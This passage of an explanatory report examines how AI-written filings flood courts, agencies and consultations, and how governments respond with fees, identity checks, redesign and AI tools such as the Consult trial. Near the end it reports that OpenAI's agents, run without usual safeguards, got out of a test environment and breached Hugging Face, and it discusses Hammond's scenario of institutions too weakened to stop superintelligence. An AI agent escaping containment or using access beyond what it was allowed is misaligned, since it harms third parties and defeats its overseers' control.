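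The usual reply is that agencies can see bulk filing and discount it. Marcum and Paine, two former federal officials who used to read public comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that American law does not require an agency to consider how many comments it receives. The substance of each distinct argument matters instead, and a very large total may contain few comments that help improve a rule. In Japan, the ministry could count comments by sender.

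This works less well when the decision makers are politicians, who may reasonably care how many people object. The number of comments can also influence people who never see them. In 2026 reporters wrote that a proposed rule on federal grants had attracted 500,000 comments. The true figure was a little over 164,000, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). A flaw in the government's website, since fixed, had let people inflate the total. The other 336,000 or so comments did not exist, so they took no staff time to read.

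Discounting bulk comments also hurts people who wrote their own. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments officials receive, the less credible all comments become. Someone who wants an unpopular proposal approved may therefore benefit from fake opposition to it. The Brennan Center says regulators already tend to favour a few technical comments, often from industry, over comments about values and preferences. If regulators become more suspicious of ordinary letters, this bias will probably grow.

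A court or records office is worse placed than an agency running a consultation. Even if it sees that 500 requests are part of a campaign, it may still have to answer most of them, depending on its legal powers to refuse. An organiser who wanted to exhaust officials would have more reason to target such a body, as some already have with election offices. The defence also depends on noticing the campaign. Klink's part in the California campaign is public partly because he took credit for it in a sponsored article. If an organiser varied the wording and kept quiet, the campaign could look much like an ordinary rise in demand.

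## What is lost when governments make filing harder again?

Officials who can't tell a campaign from an ordinary rise in demand can still make every filing slower, harder or more expensive. This is usually the quickest response to a surge, since hiring staff or rebuilding a service takes much longer. An agency that already takes payments can add a fee, and one that takes submissions online can restrict who sends them, as Japan did when it blocked some consultation responses by internet address.

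Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded with friction in 14 of their 84 suspected cases of flooding (17%). Governments had introduced AI tools in 21 cases, but most of those tools handle a single step of the work. Schmitz and colleagues still think friction could become the default, because it may be the only measure an agency can put in place once a surge has started.

### What each barrier can stop

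| Barrier | Effect on the number of filings | Effect on the length of filings | Who or what gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Large, if the fee is high enough | None | People with money or a lot at stake |
| Limit per person | Stops repeat filers | None | Many people who each file once |
| Word limit or fixed form | Little | Large | Short requests that take a lot of work |
| Identity check | Stops invented people | None | Real people with their own claims |
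| In-person appointment | Large | Little | People with free time who live nearby |
| Order against a vexatious litigant | Stops one person | Stops one person | Everyone else |
| Closing online filing | Large | Some | People who print and post AI-written letters |

A word limit is the most direct answer to qualitative flooding. The law firm CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* suggests that British organisations consider word limits and structured formats, but it names none that have adopted them, so there are no results to judge yet. Someone can ask a chatbot to cut a 150-page complaint to two pages, and the official then has only two pages to read. People who write without AI may find the limit harder to meet, especially if their case is complicated. A word limit also does nothing about a one-sentence request for fifteen years of expense claims, and people can split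 one long complaint into ten short ones unless the office also limits the number of complaints.

A limit per person works only if the office knows who is filing. This is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems, which would let software enforce the limit. An identity check would also have blocked the millions of comments on net neutrality that one student sent under invented names. But most of the new volume seems to come from real people with claims of their own, who would pass the check. Identity checks also delay honest people who have trouble proving who they are, as California's check on unemployment claims did during the pandemic.

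Orders against vexatious filers take too much work to use on a crowd. Australian officials told senators that the threshold for declaring a freedom of information applicant vexatious is very high, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, part of a Senate committee's report. An agency also can't get a declaration over several anonymous requests unless it can prove that they came from the same person.

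Closing online channels would undo an earlier gain in access. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, says online commenting brought in people with disabilities, shift workers and caregivers.

### Britain's employment tribunal fees

Employment tribunals decide disputes between workers and employers in Great Britain. Filing was free until 29 July 2013, when the government introduced fees. Workers then had to pay £390 to bring a simple claim, such as unpaid wages, to a hearing, and £1,200 for a complex one, such as unfair dismissal. The government mainly wanted tribunal users to pay part of the cost, but it also hoped to encourage settlements and deter weak claims. The fees were unrelated to AI, but they are a good test of what happens when a government makes filing expensive.

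Claims fell by 66–70% after the fees were introduced and stayed down, according to *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court judgment that ended the fees. Officials had assumed that each £100 of fee would reduce claims by 1% to 5%. Even the higher figure implies a fall of about 20% in simple claims and 60% in complex ones. The government's review estimated that an improving economy would have reduced claims by individuals by only about 8%.

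The share of claims that succeeded fell, although it should have risen if the fees had mainly kept out weak claims, as the theory of ordeals predicts. The government accepted that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases were going ahead. If two-thirds of claims disappeared and the success rate didn't rise, at least two-thirds of the successful claims disappeared too. Some of the workers with those claims may have settled with their employers instead, but in a survey of people who did not file after conciliation failed, the fees were the most common reason for not filing.

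The fee deterred claims by size much more than by merit, keeping out strong claims for small sums before weak claims for large ones. A tribunal would normally order the employer to refund a winner's fee, but only about half of winners were paid in full. Suppose a winner has a 50% chance of collecting both the award and the fee, and otherwise gets nothing. Someone owed £500 then risks £390 for a possible £890, which is worthwhile only if their chance of winning is above 88%. For someone owed £5,000, the fee is worth paying if that chance is just over 14%.

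Between 2012–13 and 2015–16, as this arithmetic predicts, the share of successful race discrimination claims that won less than £3,000 fell from 34% to 8%, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760.

The government expected 77% of claimants to get a full or partial low-income discount on their fees, but by 2016 only about 29% did. A worker whose household had £3,000 in savings paid the full fee, even if the money was a redundancy payment they had just received. The minister could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but did so only 31 times in a year with 86,130 individual claims. After discounts, the fees covered about 13% of the tribunals' costs, while officials had expected about a third.

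### Why the Supreme Court struck the fees down

The trade union UNISON challenged the fees and won in July 2017. Parliament had let the minister set fees, but not fees that prevented people from reaching a tribunal. Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, held that fees were unlawful if they created a real risk of preventing people from bringing claims, so the union did not have to find a particular worker who had been unable to pay.

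A fee can prevent access if people cannot afford it without giving up an acceptable standard of living, or if it makes a claim pointless, as when a worker must pay £390 to pursue £500. The government had also assumed that higher fees always raise more money. Lord Reed called it "elementary economics" that they do not, because a high enough price drives away people who would have paid a lower one.

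The judgment also rejected the idea that a claim benefits only the person who brings it. Employers have a reason to obey the law because any worker could bring a claim, even one who never does. In *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*, Ford sees significant implications for every system that relies on individual claimants to enforce employment or social rights. Many services that now receive AI-written claims, including Germany's social courts, work this way.

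The ruling still allows some fees. Lord Reed accepted that they can fund the courts and deter frivolous cases, and Parliament can restrict access to the courts if it does so in clear words. A modest fee might pass the same test, but it might not deter much AI-assisted filing. US federal courts charge $405, yet the number of people suing without a lawyer or a fee waiver grew by about 70% after ChatGPT's release. That fee stayed in place while the effort of writing a lawsuit fell, whereas the total cost of filing in Britain had jumped.

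### Australia proposed a fee and dropped it

In 2025 the Australian government proposed charging for freedom of information requests. Health Minister Mark Butler said that anonymous requests were inundating the government and that many surely came from AI or bots, according to Region (2025), a news site. The bill would have banned anonymous requests and let ministers set application fees by regulation. Officials planned fees broadly in line with those of Australian states, which charge A$30 to A$57.65. People asking for their own information, who make about three-quarters of requests, would have paid nothing.

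The evidence about AI was thin. Some agencies had received long, confusing requests written with AI, but no rule requires agencies to record how many. The sharpest rise was at eSafety, the online safety regulator, where requests increased by 2,288% in a year. Many came from an "end eSafety" campaign that aimed to divert the agency's staff, and most arrived through a single website.

A fee of A$50 would probably have stopped much of that campaign, because few people would pay that much to press a button on a protest website. The fee would not stop a foreign government or a large company, as a lawyers' group told the Senate committee. It would burden journalists more, since a small newsroom that sends 100 requests a year would pay A$5,000.

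The lower house passed the bill in November 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025). The government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026. Opposition parties, independents and transparency groups had objected, as InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reports. Schmitz and colleagues mention the Australian fee among the responses that appear effective, but the government never charged it. Governments can make filing harder quickly only where officials already have the power to do so, and in Australia the change needed the approval of a parliament in which the government lacked enough support.

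### The Netherlands made objections less profitable for firms

Many objections to Dutch municipalities' yearly home valuations came from firms that charged their clients nothing, because the municipality paid a fixed sum toward costs if the objection succeeded. The government told the lower house of parliament that this sum was out of proportion to the firms' work. New rules to correct this took effect in January 2024, according to Gemeente.nu (2024), a news site for municipalities.

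The figures come from *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), the annual report of the Waarderingskamer, which supervises the valuations. The 2026 figures are an early count.

| Year | Homes under objection | Filed by firms on commission | Filed by everyone else | Average rise in home values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 685,000 | 305,000 | 380,000 | 17.0% |
| 2024 | 355,000 | 188,000 | 167,000 | 2.8% |
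| 2025 | 286,000 | 154,000 | 132,000 | 5.4% |
| 2026 | 220,000 | 36,000 | 184,000 | 10.6% |

The new rules probably do not explain most of the fall in objections in 2024. Objections from everyone else fell by 56% that year, compared with 38% for the firms the rules targeted. Home values had also risen much less than the year before, which gave owners less to object to. Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025) attributes part of the following year's fall to house prices as well.

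The 2026 figures are much better evidence. Home values rose almost twice as fast as in 2025, but the firms filed 77% fewer objections. The supervisor says the firms had almost stopped advertising. Objections from everyone else rose by 52,000, or 39%. Higher valuations may have prompted the increase, or the firms' former clients may have started to file for themselves, perhaps with a chatbot. Even if all 52,000 came from former clients, they replaced less than half of the 118,000 objections the firms no longer filed.

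The missing objections were probably weaker than average. The Waarderingskamer's *Rapport onderzoek afhandeling bezwaren no cure no pay WOZ 2024* (2024) found that 21.3% of the firms' objections about homes succeeded before the reform, compared with about a third of all objections about homes. The success rate should rise for 2026, but the Waarderingskamer won't have the results until May 2027. If 21.3% of the 118,000 missing objections would have succeeded, up to about 25,000 homes a year now keep a valuation that an objection would have corrected. The real number is lower because some owners filed for themselves.

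Owners lost less access than British workers did. They can still object, and many municipalities will correct a simple mistake without a formal objection. The amount municipalities paid out in costs fell from €41 million in 2023 to €14.5 million in 2025. But the reform can reduce little more, because firms now file less than a fifth of the objections about homes.

### California's law against machine participants

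California has tried to keep machines out without reducing people's access. The governor signed Senate Bill 1159 on 30 September 2026, after both houses passed it without a vote against (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). The campaign against Southern California's appliance rules helped prompt the bill.

Under *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026), AI systems and robots don't count as a "person" who may take part in processes governed by several state laws, including those on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People can still use AI for their own requests and comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency.

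The practical effect is uncertain. The staff analysis *SB 1159* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that no agency treated AI systems as people before. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, feared that an agency could declare a requester to be an AI and ignore the request. To check whether someone is an AI, officials might have to question them, even though Californians can comment at local meetings under an alias.

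The law lets agencies check submissions with the detection tools that AI companies must provide. But according to the committee's analysis, those tools cover audio, images and video, and most public comments are text.

Senate Bill 1159 would probably apply to a bot that sends thousands of records requests, or a consultant who uses AI to forge letters from residents. It would not apply to 20,000 residents who each send one letter that a chatbot wrote. Its ban on impersonation covers only people who use AI, so it would probably not cover a campaign like the broadband industry's in 2017. Most new California laws take effect the following January, so there are no results yet.

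The air quality agency at the centre of the appliance dispute is considering whether to verify that a human sent each comment. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that such safeguards would also discourage real people from taking part.

### Which barriers AI can get past

AI will weaken barriers that rely on the difficulty of reading, writing or using a website. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software, are no longer reliable, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Long forms and confusing websites will hold people back only until AI agents can fill out the forms and use the sites.

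Remote identity checks could also become less reliable. The California analysis describes thieves who took $25.6 million from a company by faking a video meeting with its executives, and an FBI warning that AI makes it easier to forge identity documents. An agency that compares a photo of a face with a photo of a passport is vulnerable to the same techniques. Checks against a government register, or a digital identity that someone had to collect in person, should remain reliable for longer.

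AI can't attend an appointment for someone or pay their fee, although a chatbot could help them apply for a waiver. Governments that want barriers to last will therefore tend to choose ones that cost money or require people to turn up. This changes who bears the burden, because writing an appeal is hardest for people with little education, whereas a fee is hardest for people with little money, though many people have little of either. Someone who has lost their job may have a free afternoon to write an appeal but not £390, while a well-paid claimant may have the money but not the time.

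Each kind of barrier also burdens society differently. A fee at least raises money, whereas nobody gains from the hours people spend on a difficult form. The Indonesian experiment with in-person applications suggests that appointments may screen people better than forms do, but appointments use staff time, which a flooded office lacks.

### Turning people away or making everyone wait

Keeping filing easy also does harm, because a stalled queue hurts everyone in it and some people with valid claims give up. The office described earlier can close 10,000 cases a week. If claims rise to 10,450 a week, it has a backlog of 23,400 after a year, and a new claimant waits a little over two weeks longer. To prevent this, the office would have to turn away about 450 people a week, or 4% of claimants.

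If the surge lasts a year, the extra wait is probably the smaller harm for most claims. If it lasts five years and the office adds no staff, the wait grows by nearly 12 weeks, even without counting the work of answering enquiries. For someone waiting for unemployment benefit, 12 weeks without income may be as bad as a refusal.

A barrier as strong as Britain's tribunal fees would turn away far too many people. If it cut the 10,450 weekly claims by two-thirds, the office would receive about 3,500 and its staff would be idle most of the time. Turning away the first 450 people a week stops the queue from growing, but turning away another 6,500 saves the government money while doing almost nothing for the people who remain.

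Officials can't easily tell in advance how strong a barrier to set. The British government badly underestimated how many people its tribunal fees would deter, and workers usually had only three months to bring a claim. Starting with a low fee and raising it if the queue keeps growing would do less damage than starting high, because people who give up on a claim may miss the deadline and lose it for good.

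Lower demand can also hide a loss of state capacity. After 2013 the employment tribunals had far fewer claims to decide, so they would have looked less strained. But workers could enforce most employment rights only at a tribunal, so the rights stayed in the law while far fewer people could use them. In Lindvall and Teorell's terms, the link between the policy and its intended outcome had weakened.

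Other kinds of friction need not have this effect. A check that removes only invented people leaves the link intact, and may strengthen it by freeing staff to deal with real claims. A government may also decide that it can't justify a hearing for every £500 dispute, and it can make that policy choice openly by changing the law. Leaving the right in place while pricing people out of it is closer to the "hidden politics" that Moynihan and colleagues describe in welfare programmes.

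## Can governments add enough capacity to keep up?

To handle more claims without turning people away, an office can hire staff, change the service so that each claim takes less effort, or have AI do part of the work. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit government response in 56% of their 84 cases, but it was usually small, such as guidance on using AI. They think extra capacity could avoid the unfairness of fees and limits if governments build it before a surge.

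### Hiring takes longer than a surge

Caseworkers can read a rambling letter, phone the writer and make a judgement. But their cost rises in proportion to the workload, and few legislatures will pay for a much larger staff when the surge might be temporary.

Even an agency with permission to hire may not get people in time. The IRS lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and began hiring again that August. In *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance*, Chen (2026) reports that the agency had approval to hire about 3,500 people to handle taxpayers' accounts and letters and 1,900 to process returns. By 1 January, less than four weeks before the filing season opened, it had filled 66% of the accounts jobs but only 3% of the processing jobs. It also cut back training for new staff. In late February it obtained special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly,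 and that campaign was still under way after the season ended, according to NOTUS's *2026 Tax Season 'Largely Successful' Despite DOGE Cuts, Watchdog Finds* (2026).

Meanwhile, manual processing slowed. The average paper return took 36 days to process in fiscal 2025, up from 27 the year before, according to Chen. During the 2026 season, the agency had 17% more returns and letters that needed manual handling than a year earlier, even though it had prioritized this work over answering phones.

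Staff cuts can also make it harder to redesign services or adopt AI. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) covers the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000 people. Many of the government's AI specialists were easy to dismiss because they had joined recently and were still on probation. The administration also closed 18F, a small team that built digital services for other agencies.

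### Redesign leaves less to read

A free-text letter takes time to process because an official has to work out what the person wants, which rule applies and which facts are missing. A form with fixed boxes collects the facts in a known order, so software can check that they are complete and settle the simple cases. The form also limits how much people can write, though those whose circumstances don't fit the boxes still need a way to explain.

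Pre-filled tax returns remove more of the work. In Estonia, the tax authority fills in each return with the wages and other income it already knows about. People log in with their national digital identity, correct any mistakes and approve the return. The Estonian government says this usually takes three to five minutes, and about 98% of returns are filed online. A chatbot can save people little effort on a return like that, so it is unlikely to increase the number of returns much. Pre-filling works best for people whose employers report their wages, because self-employed people still have to supply most of the figures.

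A government can also pay benefits without waiting for a claim. In 2021 the IRS used tax returns it already held to send monthly advance payments of an enlarged child tax credit, and most families did nothing to get them. Under the Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts such payments, child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the payments and other pandemic aid had ended. The size of the credit probably explains more of the fall than the way the IRS paid it.

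Automatic payment still left some work. Families who had not filed a return had to register, and some of the poorest never did. Everyone else had to report on their next return what they had received, which could cause the same kind of mismatch as the stimulus payments had.

These methods suit services where the rules are clear and the government already has the facts. They do little for a lawsuit, a complaint about a school or a request for old expense claims, because the work there consists of resolving a dispute or searching for records. South Korea has a mandatory digital identity system, yet its online civil courts are still among the more severe cases Schmitz and colleagues found.

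Redesign is also slow, because it often needs new laws and agreement between agencies. Schmitz and colleagues counted redesign as a response in only 13 of their cases (15%), and every example was minor, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is genuine. Governments can also discontinue a finished system, as the Trump administration did in 2025 with Direct File, the IRS's free tax-filing software.

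### What AI can do inside an office

Governments can introduce AI tools much faster than a new benefits system, and had adopted such tools in 21 of the 84 cases. The tools can help at four stages, each with higher stakes than the last.

Triage means sorting filings by subject and urgency. A mistake usually just delays a case, though the delay can be serious if the case concerns an eviction. Summarising could help South Africa's financial ombud with the 150-page complaints it receives, but a summary might leave out a crucial fact, and an adjudicator who reads only the summary would not notice the omission. Drafting produces a reply or decision letter for an official to check.

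Fully automated decisions involve no official. They are safest when the software can only approve claims and passes the rest to a person, because a wrong approval costs the government money but a wrong refusal can leave someone with no money to live on.

US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by spring 2026, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). They classed 445 of these, about 12%, as "high-impact", which requires them to follow minimum risk-management rules. The count shows how widely agencies have adopted AI, but not how much work it saves.

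### A trial on a Scottish consultation

The British government has published a more useful test. Its Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool for analysing responses to public consultations. The software reads all the responses and suggests a list of themes for each question. Officials can edit the list, and a language model then matches each response to the themes.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first use of Consult on a live consultation, about how Scotland should regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation asked six open questions and received more than 2,000 responses. Six officials checked the themes assigned to every answer and changed those they disagreed with.

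The Scottish officials left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. The average F1 score was 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement. F1 combines the share of the official's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the official kept. If an official assigns two themes to an answer and the tool finds only one of them, the score is 0.67. Two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation scored 0.81 against each other, so the tool came close to human agreement. The comparison probably favors the tool, though, because the Scottish officials saw its themes before choosing their own.

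The UK government's announcement, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, described the rankings of themes as nearly identical. That is fair for most themes, which moved about one place on average. But in the one question for which Makinson and colleagues give full counts, the tool's most common theme fell from 318 mentions to 250 after officials' corrections, while its second rose from 277 to 329, so the two swapped places. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

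The tool was weakest at noticing arguments that were missing from its list. Officials marked answers as "Other" almost 800 times, while the tool did so 47 times. Some of the officials' marks were mistakes, and the officials later found that an earlier, longer list had covered most of the missing themes. The weakness still matters in a consultation, because one new argument can be more important than many repeated ones.

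The trial did not measure the time saved, because nobody timed the same analysis without the tool. Officials took a median of 23 seconds to check an answer and felt that they had saved a lot of time. The government hopes to save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. That seems to be all the time officials now spend analysing consultations, so meeting the target would mean doing almost none of the work themselves.

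If 100,000 people each answered six questions, checking every answer at 23 seconds each would take about 3,800 hours, more than two years' work for one person. Answers that officials checked in five to ten seconds averaged 20 words, while those that took over a minute averaged 138. Chatbots that lengthen people's answers would therefore use up some of the time the tool saves. The government plans to stop checking every response in major consultations, which would solve this problem if officials can trust the tool.

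Counting how often each theme appears also favors whoever sends the most letters. Scully and Henderson prefer tools that look for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree, so that ten thousand letters making the same point count as one view. To cheat such a tool, a campaign would have to invent many people with different opinions, which it could still do if nobody checked identities. O'Reilly warns that better analysis cannot make up for counterfeit comments.

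### Why faster drafting may change little

Suppose a complaints office has ten people who each draft four replies a day and five people who each check eight. It sends 40 replies a day. Then a chatbot lets each drafter write 40 drafts a day. The office now produces 400 drafts a day but still sends only 40 replies, because the checkers can't work any faster.

The office could move some drafters to checking. Its best split is three drafters and twelve checkers, who can send 96 replies a day. That is 2.4 times the previous output, even though drafting is ten times as fast. If AI drafts also take twice as long to check, because the checkers have to look for invented facts, the office can send at most 52 a day.

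Checking AI-drafted text may well take longer than writing it from scratch. Lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel, which writes bills for members of the US House of Representatives, report spending more time cleaning up AI drafts from members' staff than they would spend writing the text themselves, according to Scully and Henderson.

Lewis (2026) calls the general problem "faster inefficiency" in *AI in government*. The US government keeps its employees' retirement records on paper, underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. An AI tool could extract the data from a scanned file in moments, but the pension would hardly arrive sooner if someone still had to fetch the file.

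To get the full benefit of fast drafting, an office has to issue some decisions without checking them. Several governments tried this before chatbots existed.

### Three systems that accused the wrong people

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals, so the software spread the year's income evenly across all fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they earned nothing.

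Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, but under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with years-old payslips. The number of cases the government opened rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. By the time the government stopped the practice in 2019, it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

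In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud. If a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant questions, often to an online account they no longer used, and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not reply. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum. The state later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone up to August 2015, and 85% were wrong. Even among the roughly 22,600 other findings in which employees had played some part, 44% were wrong.

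The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit cheats. A risk-scoring model helped select claims for staff to examine, and it counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then demanded full repayment over small errors, because they and the courts interpreted the law as requiring this. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 victims.

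None of these systems used a chatbot, and Robodebt's central error was simple averaging. A current language model could detect from someone's payslips that they worked only half the year. But better software would not have fixed the decision to make people disprove an accusation, or the Dutch rule that created a debt over a missing signature.

In Australia and Michigan, automation also created the opposite of flooding. The government could send accusations at almost no cost, while each person had to spend hours answering. Much of the work came back later as appeals, lawsuits and refunds, so automation added less capacity than it first appeared to.

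### Where a person must still decide

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made only by software if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Governments can pass laws allowing such decisions if those laws include safeguards. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a decision probably still counts as automated if an official approves whatever the software suggests.

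German law allows fully automatic administrative decisions only where a specific rule permits them and the official would have no discretion. A tax assessment can qualify, but a decision about whether someone's hardship is exceptional cannot. In Australia, a court held in 2018 that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision because no official had reached a conclusion.

Britain loosened its version of the GDPR rule on automated decisions in 2025, but people can still contest a significant automated decision and ask for a person to intervene. A chatbot can write that request in a minute, so an office that refuses claims automatically may still need employees to review many of them.

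Schmitz and colleagues say that it is often unclear which uses of AI the law allows, and that this uncertainty may discourage offices from preparing. They recommend that governments get legal advice on each option now.

### Does AI weaken the offices that use it?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI wears down the shared roles and norms that make courts, universities and the press work, even when it gives the right answer. They call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". In their account, people who hand their work to a machine stop developing the skill to do it. Rules disappear into software, where nobody can question them or see that they need to change. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who owes $100,000 according to a new AI system, while nobody at the agency can explain the figure. Colleagues also deal with one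 another less and lose the habit of working through disagreements.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the paper compares AI with institutions as they ought to be and overlooks cases where it might help a failing one, according to his abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Someone who has waited more than a year for an appeal hearing is not getting careful deliberation in the meantime. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed that paper and Perlman's for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship, thinks AI speeds up a decline that began long before it. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admires the paper Perlman criticizes but thinks its argument applies to generative AI and not to every possible kind of AI.

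The claim about lost skills matters most for flooding. If software handles the easy cases, new staff no longer learn from them, and the office may later lack people who can decide the hard ones or catch the software's mistakes. Michigan's figures suggest that such mistakes can go uncaught even with a person in the process.

But Hartzog and Silbey's evidence doesn't show that decline is inevitable. They cite the Dutch scandal as a case of AI falsely accusing 30,000 parents, although officials and a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm. The Scottish officials said Consult left them more time to think about policy, the opposite of what Hartzog and Silbey's argument predicts, though one short trial could not reveal a slow loss of skill. Hartzog and Silbey expect safeguards to fail because people under pressure take shortcuts, so their warning is most convincing for an office that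 rushes to adopt AI during a surge.

### Do the gains on each side cancel out?

Anyone can use a chatbot today, but an agency first has to buy a system, test it and make sure it is lawful. New America's *AI Risks Creating a ‘Demand Machine’ for Governments, Report Warns* (2026) similarly describes AI raising demand for services before it saves governments any work.

Governments have advantages too. They choose the format in which people file, they already hold many of the facts, and they do the same task thousands of times, so one good tool helps every time. How much this helps depends on how much of the work only a person can do.

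Suppose a case takes ten hours, with four for reading, two for drafting and four for deciding. AI-written filings make the reading 50% longer, but the office's own AI cuts the time for reading and drafting by 80%. Each case now takes 5.6 hours, so the same staff could handle 79% more cases. If reading had instead taken two of the ten hours, drafting one and deciding seven, each case would now take 7.8 hours, and the same staff could handle only 28% more.

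The first office could absorb a 55% rise like the one in urgent applications at the social courts of North Rhine-Westphalia. The second could not, though it could just about cope with a 21% rise like the one in information requests to British government departments. If filings doubled, as suits by American plaintiffs without a lawyer roughly did, neither office could keep up unless it let software make some of the decisions.

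Governments therefore have the advantage in taxes and simple benefits, where they can fill in the form themselves or settle a claim by rule, but the people filing have it in courts, complaints and appeals, where someone has to weigh an argument and take responsibility for the decision. An office that has bought no AI tools cannot offset the extra reading, and most of the governments in Schmitz and colleagues' cases had not introduced any in response to the surge.

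## Could flooding weaken the oversight of AI itself?

The regulators that watch AI companies also take in reports and complaints, and they rely on courts to uphold their decisions. If a flood of filings wore these institutions down, governments might be weakest just when AI became most dangerous. Samuel Hammond made this argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays republished by the think tank where Hammond is now chief economist. (Lewis Hammond, who worked with Schmitz on the study of flooding, is a different person.)

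### Hammond's argument

Hammond starts from the idea that what a government can do depends on the cost of watching people, enforcing rules and striking bargains. AI lowers these costs, but companies and individuals can adopt it faster than governments, and constitutions limit what a state may do with it. For example, an employer could secretly run a recording of a worker's face through a reliable lie detector, but the US Constitution protects suspects from being forced to testify against themselves. An earlier essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series concludes that the likely result is a "net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society".

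Hammond then describes what might follow if the US government changed little or not at all. Between 2032 and 2035, agencies can no longer keep track of a fast-growing economy, and some suffer "de facto Denial of Service attacks". A denial-of-service attack sends a website so many requests that it cannot serve its real users. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, which start sorting disputes by type, while businesses turn to private arbitration. The IRS audits far fewer people because AI accountants make everyone's taxes more complicated. By about 2045, a group of engineers is ready to switch on a superintelligent system, and no institution is strong enough to stop them. Even if the earlier stages of AI kill nobody, Hammond writes, they may raise the final risk by "upending the very institutions we'll need during the stage that does".

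Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, make the argument more general. They draw on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, who describe free societies as living in a narrow corridor between a state strong enough to crush its citizens and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or provide basic services. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, could push a country out of the corridor on either side. AGI would weaken the state if it spread faster among individuals and private groups than among governments. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than officials can follow, so some of it would go unregulated.

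But Bullock and colleagues think that AGI could let regulators monitor companies continuously and at low cost. Whether the state ends up weaker therefore depends on how quickly governments adopt the technology. Bullock and colleagues also warn that strong identity checks, an obvious defence against mass filing, could be used to track everyone.

How much flooding would weaken AI oversight depends heavily on when very dangerous systems arrive. In Hammond's scenario, institutions decay for about ten years between the first overloads and the arrival of superintelligence. If very dangerous systems arrived by 2030 instead, slow decay would matter much less than whether governments had set up capable oversight bodies in time.

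### How the predictions compare with events

| Hammond's period | Prediction | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–27 | Weakly agentic AIs leak onto the internet and infect computers | OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company |
| 2028–31 | AI lobbyists flood Congress with emails | More than 20,000 emails reached a Californian air regulator through a platform that advertises AI, though AI's part in writing them is unclear |
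| 2032–35 | AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts | Federal suits by people without lawyers are up by about 80%, but courts close them as quickly as before |
| 2032–35 | Tax audits collapse as AI complicates people's taxes | The IRS lost about a third of its auditors in a year, because the government cut staff |
| 2032–35 | Some agencies suffer "de facto Denial of Service attacks" | The US agency that analyses software flaws gave up on analysing all of them |

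The pressure has mostly arrived earlier than Hammond expected, but the failures have been milder or have had other causes. Hammond's predictions came closest on AI agents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. The agents were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant to keep them in an isolated test environment. Hammond had imagined something closer to a computer worm. Hammond's essay also predicted that the largest models would prove easy to control by about 2031, and the breach is some early evidence against that.

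IRS audit capacity collapsed, as Hammond said it would, but through a political decision that took a few months. This is awkward for the theory, because a government can deliberately weaken itself much faster than AI-written filings can weaken it.

### Who oversees AI, and what reaches them

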